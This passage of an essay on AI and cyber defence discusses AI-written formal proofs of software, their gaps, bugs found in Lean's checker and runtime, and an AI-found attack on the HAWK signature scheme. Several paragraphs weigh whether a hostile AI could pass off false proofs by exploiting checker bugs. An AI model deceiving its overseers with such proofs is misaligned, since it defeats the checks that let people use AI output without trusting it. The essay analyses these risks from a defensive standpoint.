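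But perhaps nobody will install the lamps. Yudkowsky pointed out in the same discussion that even Covid had not led to massive investment in defences prepared in advance.

### Proofs from an author nobody has to trust

Software seems a hard case for Kokotajlo's objection because people can't check a large program by looking at it, but a computer can check a formal proof about the program step by step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for AI. If the model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely, so in principle they could use a proof written by a hostile AI without having to trust the AI.

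Formal proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with a company called Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see if it crashes. For each of 239 tests, the goal was to prove that the compiled program would finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all.

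The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading data files.

This is good evidence for Buterin's view of software. Memory errors are a classic way to take over a machine, and reading the proof does not help an attacker. Within its scope, the proof removes a step from the attack graph even if nobody knew it was there, which a list of known flaws cannot do.

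### What a proof leaves uncovered

However, a proof shows only that a model of the program meets a written specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress this limit in *The proof is in the spec* and think writing the right specification is now the harder part. A banking program could be proved never to crash and still let any customer empty any other customer's account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such flaws, which break a program's unwritten rules and rarely set off the automatic alarms.

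The machine modelled in a proof may differ from the one people use. Claude's proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a fairly simple processor. Far more computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering the whole run of an ordinary x86 program on Linux. The proof covers only one program, so this gap is only beginning to close.

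The code around the proven part can also have flaws. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from the spring of 2026, the blogger kirancodes tested a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The main theorem was that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times with hostile inputs and found no memory errors in the proven code.

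It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part that opens archive files, which had no proofs at all, accepted the size stated in a file without checking it. A 156-byte file that stated a huge size could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the software every Lean program depends on. When a program requested the largest possible block of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. The total exceeded the highest number the computer could store and started again from zero, so the program got only 23 bytes and could write far more data than that.

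The proof checker can also be wrong. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that a superintelligence would supply "mathematically verifiable" tools that exploited bugs in people's proof checkers, or in their understanding of what the tools did. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed the proof checker Lean accepting a bogus proof of a theorem whose real proof is enormous. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and was fixed after its discovery. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, says a checked proof is still an important signal, but readers need to run extra tests if an AI wrote the code.

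So Ruthenis was right that these weaknesses exist. But people found them, and a bug in one checker may not exist in another. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries, for example, use a different checker, Rocq. An AI that wanted to pass off a false proof would need a bug that nobody else had found in every checker its victims used.

Even a perfect proof that a program works as designed would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because the program is designed to admit anyone who enters a valid one.

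### HAWK, and limits that nobody has proved

The one-time pad's limit is a mathematical certainty, but most of the cryptography that protects the internet rests on the weaker assumption that nobody will learn to solve a particular problem quickly. HAWK was a design of this kind. It was a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or software update really comes from its supposed sender. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team had built it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

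Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, guided by a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK is secure only if it is hard to match up certain lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that a particular hidden symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. One copy of the model dismissed the idea of using such a symmetry, but another made it work.

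The attack cut the work of recovering a secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected time as three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the old estimate, the same server would have needed roughly 28,000 years. The designers had deliberately made HAWK-256 weak and offered it as a challenge, and the larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

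According to the independent blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), HAWK is now very unlikely to become a standard. The blog describes it as worrying that the attack needed no new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Public-key cryptography, which includes signatures, depends on a handful of specially structured problems that few people have ever studied closely, so AI may find more weaknesses there.

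According to the blog, symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one secret key, are much less of a worry. Designers deliberately make them messy, so there is little structure to exploit. Mythos also attacked AES, the most common symmetric cipher, and sped up the best known attack by a factor of 200 to 800. But that attack works only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and it still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, or 20 million years at a trillion a second. The attacker would also first have to get the victim to encrypt an impossibly large number of messages that the attacker had chosen.

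The result is a setback for the part of the RAND hypothesis that relies on computation, because a supposed limit turned out to be much lower than experts had thought. A similar surprise would be a bigger setback for a missile silo. To offset a halving of the enemy's aiming error, the owner has to make the silo eight times as hard. With a good cipher, each extra bit of key doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the defender's. The defender keeps that advantage until someone finds a shortcut. The shortcut in HAWK was found before anybody depended on the scheme, but replacing a flawed signature scheme already built into millions of devices would take years.

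Some defenders can avoid the unproved problems by using a symmetric cipher. A power company, for example, can send an engineer to each substation with a secret key. A shopper and an online store that have never met have no such way to share a key in advance, so they will go on depending on public-key cryptography.
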